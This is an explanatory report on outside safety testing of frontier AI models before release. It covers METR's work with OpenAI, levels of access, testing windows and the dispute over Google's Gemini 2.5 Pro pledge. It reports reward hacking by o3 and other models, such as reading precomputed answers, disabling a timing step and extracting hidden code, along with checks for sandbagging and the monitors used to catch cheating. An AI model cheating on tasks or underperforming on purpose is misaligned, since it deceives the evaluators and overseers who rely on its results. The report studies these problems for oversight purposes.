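# Independent testing of frontier AI models before release: what a demand for access must specify

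## What outside testing before release involves

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do most of this work themselves. They also give access to outside evaluators, which are government institutes, nonprofits and other companies that the developer neither owns nor governs. These evaluators look mainly for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or acting for long periods without human control. They also test the safeguards meant to prevent access to these abilities.

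Evaluators specialise. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment for this, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free use of their models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI has used in its assessments. The UK AI Security Institute, which started work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025, is a government body with its own testing teams. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded a US AI Safety Institute that, as Christina Knight told the legal publication Lawfare,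 grew out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming work, and published its findings with a dated log of the job from contract to release.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI usually sets such terms. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract extracts that require evaluators to submit publications for written approval and to keep an unreleased model's outputs confidential. OpenAI also offers to pay its evaluators, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

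On 4 November OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. A day later METR received a second connection, which let it read the model's reasoning. This connection lacked "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the developer keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends or receives. Evaluators care about retention because stored test questions could end up in later training data.

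METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions that outside testing could not settle, including whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI knew of any evidence that contradicted METR's results. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. METR did not verify the answers and assumed in its assessment that they were true.

Meanwhile, the model was changing. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on 7 November, and METR learned on the 11th that this was the final one. On the 12th, METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. Ten days passed between first access and that report, but METR collected all its results on the final model after the bug warning, which came only two days before the report was due.

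The tests need a collection of tasks and a harness (or scaffold), which is software that lets the model run commands, see what happens and try again. METR used 170 tasks, most with a measured completion time for a skilled person. It plotted the model's success rate against those times and fitted a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

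A low score can mean a weak model or a poor test. Evaluators try to rule out a poor test through elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (fragments of text) for each attempt, the most it had allowed to that date, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which did worse than METR's. Other methods include better prompts, further training on the kind of task being tested, and breaking the model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists all of these methods and says its testers are still a long way from being able to claim that they can draw out as much as a determined user might.

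Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. METR ran an automated monitor over 385 attempts, and the monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating. Staff read those and judged that 14 were real cheating. Marking the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It found none, but called the sample very limited and drew no confident conclusion.

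METR's final estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, GPT-5, in terms of the dangers of AI greatly speeding up AI research and of AI sustaining itself outside human control. It did not assess misuse, biological weapons or the model's alignment. OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the report 19 November, the day OpenAI released the model.

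### Depth of access

Most of what METR did on that occasion required only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. Evaluators call this black-box access. The term comes from software testing, as do grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as a limited view of a system's inner workings and white-box access as full use of them, including the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the values passing through the network as it runs) and the gradients (which show how a small change in one place would alter the result).

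Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access who asks 100 times has roughly a 1% chance of seeing it. A tester with grey-box access can read the probability the model assigns to each token, and so calculate how likely the answer is without having to generate it. A tester with white-box access can use the model's gradients to search automatically for a wording of the question that makes the answer common.

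The line between grey-box and white-box access is not settled. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, among the techniques that need white-box access or something close to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. A campaigner who asks only for "grey-box access" therefore leaves open whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model, which is one of the better ways to find abilities that safety training has hidden.

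Casper and colleagues add another kind of access, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and tested the system. OpenAI's answers to METR's questions are an example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators often get only black-box access through a programming interface, at the developer's discretion.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reverse-engineer parts of a model, and that arranging safe access takes staff time a company may not have. Like Casper and colleagues, they answer that a developer can let evaluators run white-box methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. This addresses the worry about theft fairly well but does less to reduce the staff time needed.

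A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can use one without seeing the model's internals, and Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box access. If an ordinary model declines to explain how to grow a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or is refusing. The distinction matters because users regularly find ways around refusals. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5, it gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. A dishonest evaluator could misuse such a model.

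The other is the raw chain of thought, the unsummarised reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model was unable to do better or chose not to. The reasoning may show which, and may also show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Testers with good access may still be unable to measure a model's capabilities reliably. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness; in one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400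 hours) if those attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged the model unlikely to pose the gravest risks, relying on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the general trend in AI capabilities.

### How testing became a demand

The first prominent promise of outside testing came in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They pledged internal and external security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts", according to the official fact sheet (archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in an Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, that the companies had not said who would audit the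 technology or hold them to account. That November, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England, and a UK government statement records their support for international collaboration on external evaluation.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies assessing risk "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Those carrying out the evaluations might include "independent third-party evaluators" and home governments. The company judges what is appropriate, and a developer that commissioned no outside evaluation could argue that it had nothing to consider. The signatories also affirmed external red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, as a current best practice they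 would implement, and agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. These commitments did not specify how long an evaluator should have, what it should see or what it could publish.

In the first half of 2024, a critic could fairly say that developers were barely using outside evaluators. Casper and colleagues found at the start of that year that developers mostly evaluated unreleased and proprietary models in-house and disclosed the results selectively. In the outside audits they knew of, auditors had black-box access and a little documentation. METR's list of public reports has a gap of almost seventeen months between one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and the next, on GPT-4o, in August 2024. That list would not include any confidential work, however, and the UK institute did run several pre-deployment tests in its early period.

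Between August 2024 and November 2025, METR published nine reports in partnership with developers, though some covered models already on the market. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators by autumn 2026. By then, leading developers had also pledged to embed some evaluators inside their companies.

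Complaints about the terms of access have continued since the shortage ended. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators who sometimes had days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had, and who shared a single connection with other testers and hit usage limits before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release.

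There is still a reasonable case for modest access. The AI Security Institute can complete its lightest tier of automated tests within a few days and uses them to decide whether a model needs closer study. Charnock and colleagues accept that a window of one to three weeks can expose obvious vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, notes that few organisations are qualified to do rigorous assessments and that a company's own teams know their systems best. If evaluators are scarce, examining every minor update in depth would be a poor use of their time.

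Access is inadequate, then, when the testing it allows cannot support the claim that a developer bases on it. A few days of automated questions may support the claim that a model showed no obvious jump in ability, but not the claim that it is safe. The UK institute considers the science too young for any outside evaluation to certify safety. Access becomes token when a developer can say that outsiders tested a model even though the testing was too shallow, short or restricted to support a conclusion about its safety. A demand for testing has to rule that out in its wording. The dealings between developers and evaluators since 2024 can help show which terms would do so, on depth of access, time, publication, the choice of evaluators and models in internal use.

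## METR and OpenAI, 2024–2025: how short were the testing windows

Testing time seems the easiest term to specify in a demand, because it can be counted in days. Between September 2024 and November 2025, METR tested six sets of OpenAI models before their release, and METR or OpenAI published the length of testing for five of them. The figures come from METR's reports and OpenAI's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks.

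The Substack writer miclchen collected such figures for several developers in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is more useful for finding sources than as an authority. Publications by METR and OpenAI, and press coverage of METR's o3 report, confirm the figures for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The dates for o1-preview and GPT-5 rely on miclchen's extracts from METR's reports.

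| Model and release date | METR's first access | First access to end of testing or first findings | First access to release | Length as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 3 September | 6 days | 9 days | METR, quoted by miclchen: dates only |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | About 20 February | – | 7 days | METR: a week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | – | – | – | OpenAI: 15 days; METR, quoted by miclchen: three weeks |
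| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 10 July | 22 days | 28 days | METR, quoted by miclchen: three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | 4 November | 10 days | 15 days | METR: two weeks |

METR received o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, on 28 August and so had 12 days to test it. The sixth set, the full o1 of December 2024, is not in miclchen's list.

### Why the figures disagree

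In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR's evaluation "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote of "only three weeks" for the same work. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted working days, since three calendar weeks contain 15 of them, but OpenAI gave no start or end date in the card, so this is a guess. A contract that promised "15 days" without specifying calendar or working days could give an evaluator either about two weeks or three.

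The access period can also be longer than the time spent testing. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before release but described three weeks of evaluation, and the difference is roughly the six days between its preliminary results and the launch. An evaluator whose report needs the developer's approval, as METR's did, has to leave time for that review. METR had little time for it with GPT-4.5, because it received a checkpoint a week before release and published its account on release day, so it had to test the model and write up the results within those seven days.

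The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports several lengths for METR's testing window, and OpenAI could honestly have published any of them. METR had 15 days from first access to release. Its own figure of two weeks fits the 14 days from first access to 18 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report ten days after first access, seven days after receiving the final checkpoint and two days after the bug warning.

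An evaluator may learn little about the released model from time spent testing an earlier checkpoint. METR's published results for GPT-4.5, o3 and the full o1 all came from earlier checkpoints. The American and British government institutes also tested o1 before release, and were careful to describe what they tested as "a version of" the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Testing an earlier version of a model mattered less in some cases than in others. METR's figures on cheating by o3 came from an earlier version, but METR saw similar results on the released one. An early checkpoint also gives evaluators time to fix their own tests. METR read failed attempts by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks, some of which assumed tools the model did not have. Leaving those seven out raised the final model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours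 28 minutes.

Early access is useful, but it cannot replace days of testing on the final version, because a late change or fault would appear only there. A usable clause on testing time would start the count when the evaluator receives the final checkpoint, stop it when the findings are due, and restart it if the developer changes the model or discovers a bug. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so the first part of such a clause seems feasible.

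### METR's complaint about o3

METR complained in its evaluation report that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and had "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation effort to bring higher scores.

Evaluators often attach such caveats, but this one mattered more because, according to OpenAI, METR had already measured abilities in o3 and o4-mini beyond those of other public models and beyond its own projections from past trends. The 50% time horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. METR got these results with simple scaffolds. Better ones would probably have raised them further, though METR could not say by how much, and underestimating a model's abilities is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

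METR's access was also limited in ways that more time would not have fixed. OpenAI shared only some of its internal test results. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI concedes in its summary of the work that outputs might not reveal sandbagging and that detecting it reliably will probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, or suggest that a longer testing window would have settled the question. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* quotes METR's view that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI's summary mentions testing during development as one possible addition.

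### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

Shortly before o3's release, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing and that sources attributed the faster pace to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers found worrying abilities in GPT-4 only after two months. One person who was testing o3 at the time called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

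The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to see whether they could be made more dangerous, for example in biology, but had fine-tuned only older, weaker ones. They said it was also testing checkpoints instead of the models it later released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no agreed standard required fine-tuning. It also said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

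METR's work lends some support to the point about automation. With the monitor it ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its staff had to read only a small share of the attempts, and the monitor caught 95% of the cases in a collection of known cheating by other models. But METR could measure that rate only because people had already spent time finding the examples. Automation speeds up the search for known problems, but it probably helps less with finding an ability that nobody has thought to look for. Two months of probing GPT-4 may have turned up such an ability.

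Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that checkpoints are nearly identical unless they receive both versions. OpenAI went further on fine-tuning in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them in biology and cybersecurity. Outside experts then reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments. It chose a review because few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiments. This partly answers the complaint, but gpt-oss was not OpenAI's most capable model, and the newspaper's sources had been worried about the newer, stronger ones.

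The newspaper's "days" and METR's "three weeks" on o3 can both be accurate, because OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and, later, the final launch candidates. A tester who joined late, or who tested only the launch candidates, could have had less than a week, while METR spent three weeks on earlier checkpoints.

The six months for GPT-4 should also be read with caution. In a passage of the model's system card that miclchen quotes, OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before release, but it did not state how long any of them had access. The six months may therefore describe the whole exercise better than any single tester's access. If so, comparing them with the days METR had with o1-preview exaggerates the decline somewhat, though hardly enough to account for all of it.

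### What more time buys

METR reported that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the models may have failed because of their tools or instructions rather than a lack of ability. Someone has to diagnose each such failure, change the setup and run the task again, and METR ran out of time before it had worked through them all.

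A short test can thus establish the least that a model can do. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper limit on what it can do, and further rounds of repairs and reruns bring the measured minimum closer to that limit.

METR published part of its account of the full o1 after the release decision it might have informed. OpenAI released the model in December 2024, and METR dates its update on o1 and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31 January 2025. METR had promised that this fuller account would cover o1's general autonomy and its results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

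Careful testing is still useful after a launch, and a company can restrict a model it hosts on its own servers. Short testing windows before launch are therefore reasonable when each release is a small step, but they are a poor way to decide whether to release a model at all.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods of looking for cheating by o3. On RE-Bench, staff read the attempts with implausibly high scores. In three groups of tasks where they found cheating, they then read every attempt and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. On HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks, scores are capped, so a high score is not a sign of cheating. There, METR had another AI model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for staff.

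METR compared two methods, an AI monitor and a check on high scores, on attempts by an older Claude model. Together they found five cases. Both methods caught two of them, the monitor alone caught two, and the check on high scores alone caught one. METR warned that its totals might be a significant underestimate.

The cheating METR found was very uneven across tasks. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts on HCAST, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. In one case, the model was supposed to write fast code but instead searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off a step that the timing depended on, so its code appeared to run almost instantly. An evaluator who missed this would have credited o3 with a skill it had not shown,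 so rushed testing can inflate scores as well as lower them.

METR published those details on 5 June, seven weeks after o3's release, along with experiments to help interpret the cheating. It asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans respected the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

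These experiments suggest that the model often recognises what the user wants and disregards it. This is more serious than cheating that only reflects badly written tasks, and OpenAI did not include it in its release-day summary.

Another check depended more on access than on time. METR wrote a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a passage is to contain cheating. OpenAI ran it over the model's reasoning in 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and sent back the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. The method let OpenAI share some evidence while keeping the rest of the reasoning private, and other developers could use it the same way.

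METR had fuller access for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, a question METR had been unable to settle for o3. OpenAI's answers to a new checklist also gave METR more confidence that its measurements were not misleading. GPT-5 had the longest testing window in the table as well, so the record does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra time and how much from the extra access. But another week spent reading o3's outputs would probably not have settled whether o3 was underperforming on purpose.

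### A drop after GPT-4, then wide variation

METR's testing windows varied widely rather than shrinking steadily. It had nine days between first access and release with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, 28 with GPT-5 and 15 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The o3 evaluation, at 15 days or three weeks of work, falls between the extremes. The Financial Times reported six months for GPT-4, which suggests that the windows dropped sharply once, before September 2024, and then varied. The drop was not uniform across kinds of testing, since OpenAI gave some outside red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024.

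These five windows are all for one evaluator, and miclchen warns that published lengths may not represent the industry. The few figures for later tests and other organisations are similar. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, and Anthropic's evaluators have often had about a week or less. Only GPT-5's window, four weeks if counted up to release, reaches the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

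METR had almost twice as long to test GPT-5 as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged an incremental improvement. A company might reasonably allow more time for bigger advances, which would explain the difference, but not why METR had six days to test o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly released reasoning model.

The work that has to fit into a testing window has also grown. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It managed two attempts at each with the final model and three with an early checkpoint, and scored them by hand. The model failed every time, but two attempts are little evidence of what it could do. METR also could not complete a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's scaffold, partly because of infrastructure problems that it might have fixed in a longer window.

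In its November 2025 account of how it works with outside testers, OpenAI set no minimum testing time.

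## Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: a campaign over a vaguely worded testing pledge

METR and OpenAI at least disclosed who had tested OpenAI's models and roughly for how long. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the public could not find out whether any outsider had tested it. Google took almost five months to say whether the UK institute had received the model. By then PauseAI, an activist group, had persuaded 60 British parliamentarians to sign an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had made in Seoul a year earlier.

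### What Google disclosed, and when

Google released the model on 25 March as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, without any information on safety testing. TIME reports that within days it was available to everyone with a free account, which meant hundreds of millions of people. Fortune magazine asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google mentioned internal tests but did not answer the question, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

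On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the safety report was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, at the production launch.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It lists automated tests, red-teaming by specialist teams and a review by an internal council, but no outside testers. This is easy to miss because the list includes "assurance evaluations" by people "who sit outside of the model development team", though they still worked inside Google. When Google revised the card, it added that these people "independently assess" its governance decisions. A demand for independent testing therefore has to specify that the tester is independent of the company.

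Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that perhaps Google had not finished its safety testing, or perhaps it had a new policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users. Google replied that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

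On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. The 9 May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), states that both staff and outsiders evaluate the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gives only the internal results. Google's staff did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks. The card indicates that the outside testers covered the subject, but readers could not see what they found.

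In the same version, Google disclosed that the March model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk without extra protection, and judged that the model had not reached that level. An outside cybersecurity team would probably still have wanted to check this result before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

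In June Google described the terms of its outside testing. Several groups had black-box access for some weeks to a version dated 6 May. They could turn off the safety filters, but so could ordinary users of Google's developer platform. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, and Google paid them for their time. They did not test the final version. The version they tested came six weeks after the first public release in March, so this work cannot have informed the decision to launch, though outsiders may also have seen an earlier version.

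### The letter and Google's answer

PauseAI protested over the release, and its volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August, now has 63 signatories. Fourteen are members of the House of Commons. The others are peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

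The letter makes three requests. Google should define deployment so that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". It should publish "a specific timeline" for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent third parties involved in testing and give "the exact timelines of their testing procedures".

All three requests are for information, and Google could have met them in full without giving any evaluator more time or deeper access. It would only have had to accept the definition, promise a report 60 days after each launch, and state that no outsider had tested the model beforehand. The letter does not ask for a minimum testing period, a specific depth of access or a right for testers to publish.

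Asking for so little made some sense. Parliamentarians without technical training can more easily support a complaint about a broken promise than a new testing standard, and the Seoul text had not promised access to anyone. Disclosure can also create pressure for testing, because a company that must report having no outside evaluators while its competitors name theirs has a reason to find some.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It told Fortune that its models underwent safety checks as part of its development process, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It told TIME that its outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.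 Both answers can be true only if Google's "development process" continues after a model's public release.

### How Google and its critics read the same pledge

The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, but the dispute was over what counts as deployment. Doshi described an experimental release as a limited one, meant to collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. That description poorly fits a release to every free user, though a limited release is a respectable way to introduce a product, since a small group of users can find faults that testers miss. The letter's definition would have settled this case, but it would miss a model that a company gives privately to selected business customers. A tighter clause would count a model as deployed on the first day that anyone outside the company, other than a contracted tester, can use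 it.

Even that clause leaves open which version must go to the testers. Google released an experimental version in March, a preview in April that PauseAI considers essentially the same model, and another preview in May. It repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version and relied on the March results for the other risks. A pledge to test "the model" could refer to any of these versions. The drafter can require testing for the first version that outsiders can use and for any later version that the developer presents as more capable.

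The words "as appropriate" in the first Seoul commitment also left the use of outside evaluations to Google's judgement. The government evaluators the commitment mentions are those of a company's home country, which for Google is the United States. Google could therefore withhold the model from the UK institute before release without breaking the letter of the commitment. PauseAI seems to have recognised this, since its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first commitment.

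Google also had a technical argument for not testing every release in full. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, models developed before the next regular tests should not reach a dangerous level. Its Gemini 2.0 results made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. This approach is a sensible way to save effort while progress is gradual. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, so the safety margin had narrowed by its release. Google responded by planning more frequent tests, as its rules require.

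Replacing "as appropriate" with a specific condition that requires testing would remove the company's discretion. For example, a developer could promise that at least one outside evaluator will test, before deployment, any model it advertises as its most capable. Under that promise, Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as its "most advanced model for complex tasks" would have required a test.

PauseAI had a stronger case on the eighth commitment, which is to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. Reporters asked Google directly in April, and Google did not answer for months. In Google's defence, the commitment sets no deadline and does not require names, and "third party external testers" is at least a partial explanation. A related pledge on transparency also exempts information whose release would increase risk, or would reveal commercial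 secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It is hard to see how a yes or no about the UK institute could qualify. Google's eventual answer, as TIME reported it, also left out the American institute, which Fortune had asked about too.

A deadline and a list of required disclosures would have prevented most of this argument. On the day of deployment, the developer would publish each outside evaluator's name, the version it tested, the dates its access began and ended, and the risks it examined. If nobody outside the company had tested the model, the developer would have to say so. The letter's third request is similar, but it sets no deadline for Google to publish the information and does not specify which version the information should cover.

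### What Google has disclosed since

Google published safety information faster for its next major model, Gemini 3. In November 2025 it issued a model card and safety results on the day it released the model. The blogger thezvi noted this but complained that the outside testers were still anonymous. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks separately.

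A few weeks later, in a post of 11 December about its expanded partnership with the UK institute, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. It had named the same three to TIME. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described Google DeepMind as a company that often mentions outside assessment without identifying the assessors. This is probably because Google was willing to name some of its partners in general, but not to record in each model's documents who had tested it. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that outsiders usually cannot tell whether such assessors may discuss their work, or how rigorous it was.

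Google can also still decide whether to involve outsiders at all. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, provides for external parties "where required or appropriate". That wording is in version 3.1, which the company's *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 April 2026, more than a year after the dispute began. Google still publishes model cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026.

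Fuller disclosure is possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of company practices, lists nine outside testers for one developer and what each examined. It also records the longest continuous access any of them had before release, between two and three weeks.

### What the campaign gained and what compliance would cost

The campaign's clearest gain was the admission that the UK institute had received the model only after its release. Without it, a reader of Google's statement to Fortune could reasonably have assumed that the institute had tested the model beforehand. The campaign also led to three testers being named. But in its published reply, Google accepted none of the letter's requests. Google later published documents for Gemini 3 promptly, which partly met the second request, but journalists and Bankston had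 been pressing for timely reports since April, so the letter may have had little to do with the change.

Location was part of the reason PauseAI chose Google. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on the company because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had done similar things or worse. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and by the end of August xAI had not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still placed Google DeepMind among its three highest-graded companies.

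Google could easily have named the testers, since it knew who they were and later published some of the names itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that companies may have to withhold some details, including information that could help someone cause harm, but doubts that such reasons account for most of the current secrecy. Publishing safety results at launch is harder, because the release has to wait until staff finish the evaluations and write them up. Google took 34 days to publish detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it could not have started that work earlier, same-day publication would have delayed a leading model by up to five weeks, a serious disadvantage in a competitive market.

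Outside testing before release would have added to that delay, and it is hard to show what it would have prevented in this case. Google reported that its outside testers found the May version about as capable of scheming as other models, and its chemical and biological advice too general to help an attacker. Google's internal tests also placed the model below every level the company treats as dangerous. But the case for testing before release rests on the fact that nobody could have known in March what the outside testers would find.

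Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". A law could impose penalties that the Seoul commitments lack. But if its drafters copied the Seoul wording, a regulator would still have to argue with Google about when a model counts as deployed and whether outside testing was appropriate.

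## The UK and US government institutes as recipients of access

Google could wait until after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the UK's AI Security Institute access because the institute had no right to earlier access, and it still has none. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (18 November 2026), points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. CAISI, its American counterpart, also depends on agreements with developers. A campaigner must therefore decide whether to ask for access for a government institute, an independent nonprofit or both. The choice affects who may publish a finding and who can act on it.

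### Agreements and tests

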